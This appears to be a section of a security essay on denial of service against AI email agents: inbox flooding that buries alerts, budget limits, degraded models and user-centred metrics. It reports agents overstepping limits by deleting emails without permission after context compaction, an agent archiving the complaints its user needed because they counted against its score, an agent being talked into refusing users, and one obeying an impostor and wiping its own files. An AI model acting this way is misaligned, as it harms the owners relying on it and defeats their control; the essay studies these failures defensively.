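### Burying the message that matters

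An attacker can also hide a message that the owner needs without attacking the agent itself. MITRE's *Email Bombing* (2025), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers who send an address so many emails that they bury the legitimate ones, which may include security alerts, help desk tickets and messages from clients. MITRE classes the technique as an attack on availability, even though the mailbox may still work normally.

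Attackers usually flood an inbox by having a program enter the victim's address in thousands of sign-up forms, so that the websites send newsletters and confirmations. Payer and Wüest (2026), in *Subscription Bombing*, analysed 24 such attacks on European organisations in late 2024. The average attack delivered 1,957 emails, at a rate of 1,516 an hour, to people who normally received fewer than ten an hour. Underground services charge as little as $1 per thousand emails.

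Payer and Wüest say that an attacker who floods an inbox often aims to hide one email. In a 2024 case, the flood contained the confirmation of an iPhone that a thief had bought with the victim's card. Attackers also use floods to create a problem and then offer to solve it. Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext* describes recent attacks in which someone posing as IT support contacts the victim on Microsoft Teams just as the flood peaks.

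These emails are hard to filter because they come from genuine companies. In the attacks that Payer and Wüest examined most closely, Microsoft's spam filter would have let more than 70 percent of the emails into the inbox. A stricter filter can help the attacker by blocking genuine messages too. *Guardian Digital logs 158,699 blocks in email flood* (Laguilles, 2026) describes an attack on a US manufacturer in which the early filters also caught messages from customers and suppliers. The security company corrected its rules partly by asking staff which emails were missing.

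### When an agent reads the inbox

Unlike a person, an agent can read 2,000 emails without getting bored. If it reads them all and flags the bank's alert, the attack has failed. The owner may never see the flood of emails, so they would have less reason to believe a caller who offers to fix it.

That depends on the agent having enough time and money. Suppose the average attack hits the earlier example agent, which handles 960 messages an hour in eight parallel sessions at 5 cents each. The flood lasts about 77 minutes, and an alert that arrives at the end waits 45 minutes behind the backlog. Reading every message costs the owner about $98, while the attacker pays about $2. With a spending cap of $20 a day, the agent stops reading after 25 minutes, so a thief could wait half an hour before using the stolen card.

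A single shared session would be worse. The agent could handle only 120 of the 1,516 emails an hour, and OpenClaw's default queue would drop more than 90% of the emails. If the queue dropped an alert, the model would later get only a short summary of it.

The owner could save money by having simpler software sort the mail first. *Measure Before You Train* (Lucca, 2026) compared eleven ways of sorting 231 real emails from one person's inbox. A simple statistical classifier took less than a millisecond per email, but it ignored 18 percent of the emails that needed a reply or other action. The best language model ignored 4 percent. Making the classifier more cautious reduced the proportion it ignored to 10 percent, or 7 of 68 emails. The sample is small and contains no flood, but it suggests that simpler sorting can hide important messages even on a normal day.

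Skipping all automatic mail would remove most of a subscription flood at almost no cost, but it would also remove the bank's alert. The owner would have to list in advance the senders whose automatic messages matter, and would still miss the confirmation from a shop they had never used.

A long inbox can also make the agent lose its instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that was told to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told. It deleted nothing until its context reached 100,000 tokens and the software replaced the history with a summary. After that, it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after the summary reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

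The researchers didn't simulate an attack, but a flood of emails would bring an agent to that point much sooner. If each email is 500 tokens long, the average subscription attack contains nearly a million tokens. If the agent then started tidying the inbox, it could delete the alert, which the attacker had only buried under other emails.

Some agents also fail to finish the job. In one run from *EmailBench* (2026), a test of agents on office email, the agent said it would continue collecting messages, then stopped without delivering the report the user wanted. Others do the job badly because of their instructions. In a test from *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an agent was told that billing complaints would count against its performance score. It archived all four messages about billing complaints that its user most needed to see.

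An owner who reads their own email notices a flood of messages. Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a common excuse as people hand over their inboxes. If the excuse is true, the owner may not learn about the message until someone asks why they never replied.

### Weaker models and shorter answers

The owner's service can also get worse gradually. If the software switches to a cheaper model or shorter answers once strangers have used most of the daily budget, the owner gets less useful replies, although every request still succeeds and the replies may come faster.

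How much the owner loses depends on the task. In Lucca's comparison, the language model Gemma 4 31B identified the type of an email correctly 73 percent of the time. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B was faster but useless for this task, since it scored 57 percent, the same as a program that always gave the most common answer. The simple classifier scored 79 percent, so a cheap tool trained for one narrow job can outperform an expensive model at it.

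Shorter answers are likewise enough for some questions but not others. "Yes, in green, sizes 8 to 16" is a good reply to a question about a jumper, but a comparison of twenty jumpers that stops after the sixth is not much use. By the user-centred test, such a loss of usefulness is a denial of service only if strangers' messages caused it, so an owner who chose the weak model to begin with has a poor agent but hasn't been denied service.

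The owner may not notice the change, because a weak answer can sound as confident as a good one. The software could label each answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

### Six cases under three views

The three views of denial of service give different results for the failures described so far:

| Case | By what users receive | By the owner's bill | By the configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
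| Slow replies | Denial if answers come too late to be useful | The same | Heavy demand on too little capacity |
| Exhausted quota | Denial when an authorised request fails | Denial as soon as outsiders have used it up | The owner let strangers share the quota |
| Large bill, normal service | No denial | Denial if the bill is large enough | The owner agreed to answer everyone |
| Full mailbox | Denial if mail that users need cannot get in | The same | The storage limit worked as set |
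| Agent talked into refusing | Denial if users miss answers they need | The same | A malfunction, though the owner let the outsider in |
| Buried message | Denial if the owner sees it too late | The same | The agent handled its mail as set |

The first two views mostly agree, because someone who counts a large bill as a denial of service can also accept the older kinds. *OTora* (2026), which describes attacks that make agents reason for too long, points out that a long delay can make a system unusable even if its answers stay correct. Under both views, such a delay is a denial of service. When an attack exhausts a quota, the views differ only on when the denial began.

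Definitions of denial of service differ on whether causing a large bill counts. Some security researchers now include it without arguing for it. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) defines an availability attack as one that aims to slow down responses or inflate token costs. An attack that only raises the bill meets that definition but not Gligor's.

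The third view differs from the others on nearly every case that involves message volume. On this view, slow replies, an exhausted quota and a full mailbox all result from limits that somebody set and messages that the owner chose to accept. Its supporters can say the same of the buried message, though the courts that dealt with email floods did not treat an open inbox as consent to a deliberate flood.

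The three views come closest to agreeing when an outsider talks an agent into refusing to serve other people. Ash had no setting that made it do this when someone was upset with it. The owner chose to ignore OpenClaw's security advice, which explains how Alex reached Ash, but the owner didn't configure the refusal.

### Measuring the owner's service

To tell which of these cases applies, an owner needs to record what authorised users receive. In 2007, Mirkovic, Hussain and colleagues described a method for measuring this on ordinary network services in *Towards User-Centric Metrics for Denial-Of-Service Measurement*. They divide traffic into transactions, which are tasks that users care about completing, such as loading a web page. A transaction fails if it misses any of the quality requirements for its type. Their main measure is the percentage of transactions that fail.

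They preferred this to measuring traffic, which can be misleading. A defence that blocked all of an attacker's messages and 90 percent of everyone else's would score perfectly on a measure of who gets the capacity, because only legitimate messages would be using the system. According to Laguilles, the manufacturer's security company avoided a similar mistake by not treating a quieter inbox as proof of recovery, since its own filters might have caused the quiet.

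For an agent, a request could fail because the agent refused it, answered it wrongly or answered it after its deadline. The effect of a flood is then

added failures = share that fail during the flood − share that fail on a normal day

Suppose authorised users send 40 requests during a flood. The agent answers 30 properly, refuses six and answers four too late, so 25 percent fail. If 5 percent fail on a normal day, the flood probably accounts for the other 20 percentage points. With so few requests, chance could explain some of the difference, so the owner should compare several days.

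Reply time is also a useful measure, but only if the average covers completed requests and refusals are reported separately. Otherwise, an agent that answers "I'm done responding" in two seconds would improve its average.

Each kind of task also needs its own time limit. Mirkovic and colleagues allow four seconds for a person fetching email to see some response, but four hours for email passing between servers, because mail servers commonly warn the sender after that long. For some tasks they set the limit at three times the normal duration. By that rule, an agent that usually replies in 33 seconds would fail after 99, which is too strict for a question about a jumper. Deadlines based on the task, such as ten minutes for a change of address and a day for a newsletter draft, work better.

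Owners who send few requests can add test requests with known answers. Sending one an hour would cost the example agent's owner $1.20 a day. To check for buried messages, the owner could send a realistic alert from an outside address and see whether the agent flags it. Passing these tests is only modest reassurance, because an agent that misses 4 percent of important messages has a 38 percent chance of passing 24 independent tests in a row (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38).

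The last measure is time to recover, which runs from the first failed request until the agent serves its users normally again. *Measuring impact of dos attacks* judges a defence by how quickly and completely it removes the harm. For email, a complete recovery includes clearing the backlog and retrieving genuine messages that a filter held back.

### Whether easy recovery counts

The vulnerability scoring system CVSS grades how a system recovers from an attack, but the grade doesn't change the severity score, according to INCIBE's *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Ash's refusals could therefore still count as a denial of service, even though Chris ended them with one message. CERT/CC's *Recovery* lists three grades: the system recovers automatically, a user has to intervene, or the user cannot restore the service. Both of Ash's failures fall in the second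 grade, although sending a message is much less work than reinstalling email.

That is a sensible way to treat it. A quick repair limits the damage, but it can't deliver an answer that someone needed an hour ago. Ease of recovery affects whether there was a denial only if the agent recovers before the deadline. A request fails if

time to notice + time to repair + time to answer > time the task allowed

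In Ash's case the repair took seconds, but more than an hour passed before Chris stepped in. If a shop's agent had behaved this way from 4:00 pm, a customer who wrote at 4:50 about a parcel leaving at 5:00 would have lost the chance to correct the address. An owner who stepped in at 4:52 would have prevented the denial of service for that customer.

Easy recovery also depends on the agent recognising its owner. In another test from the same trial, a researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and opened a new private channel. Ash accepted the false identity, deleted its memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrative access. After that, one message from the real Chris might not have been enough to recover it. An owner therefore needs a way to stop the agent and restore its files from the machine it runs on, without the agent's cooperation.
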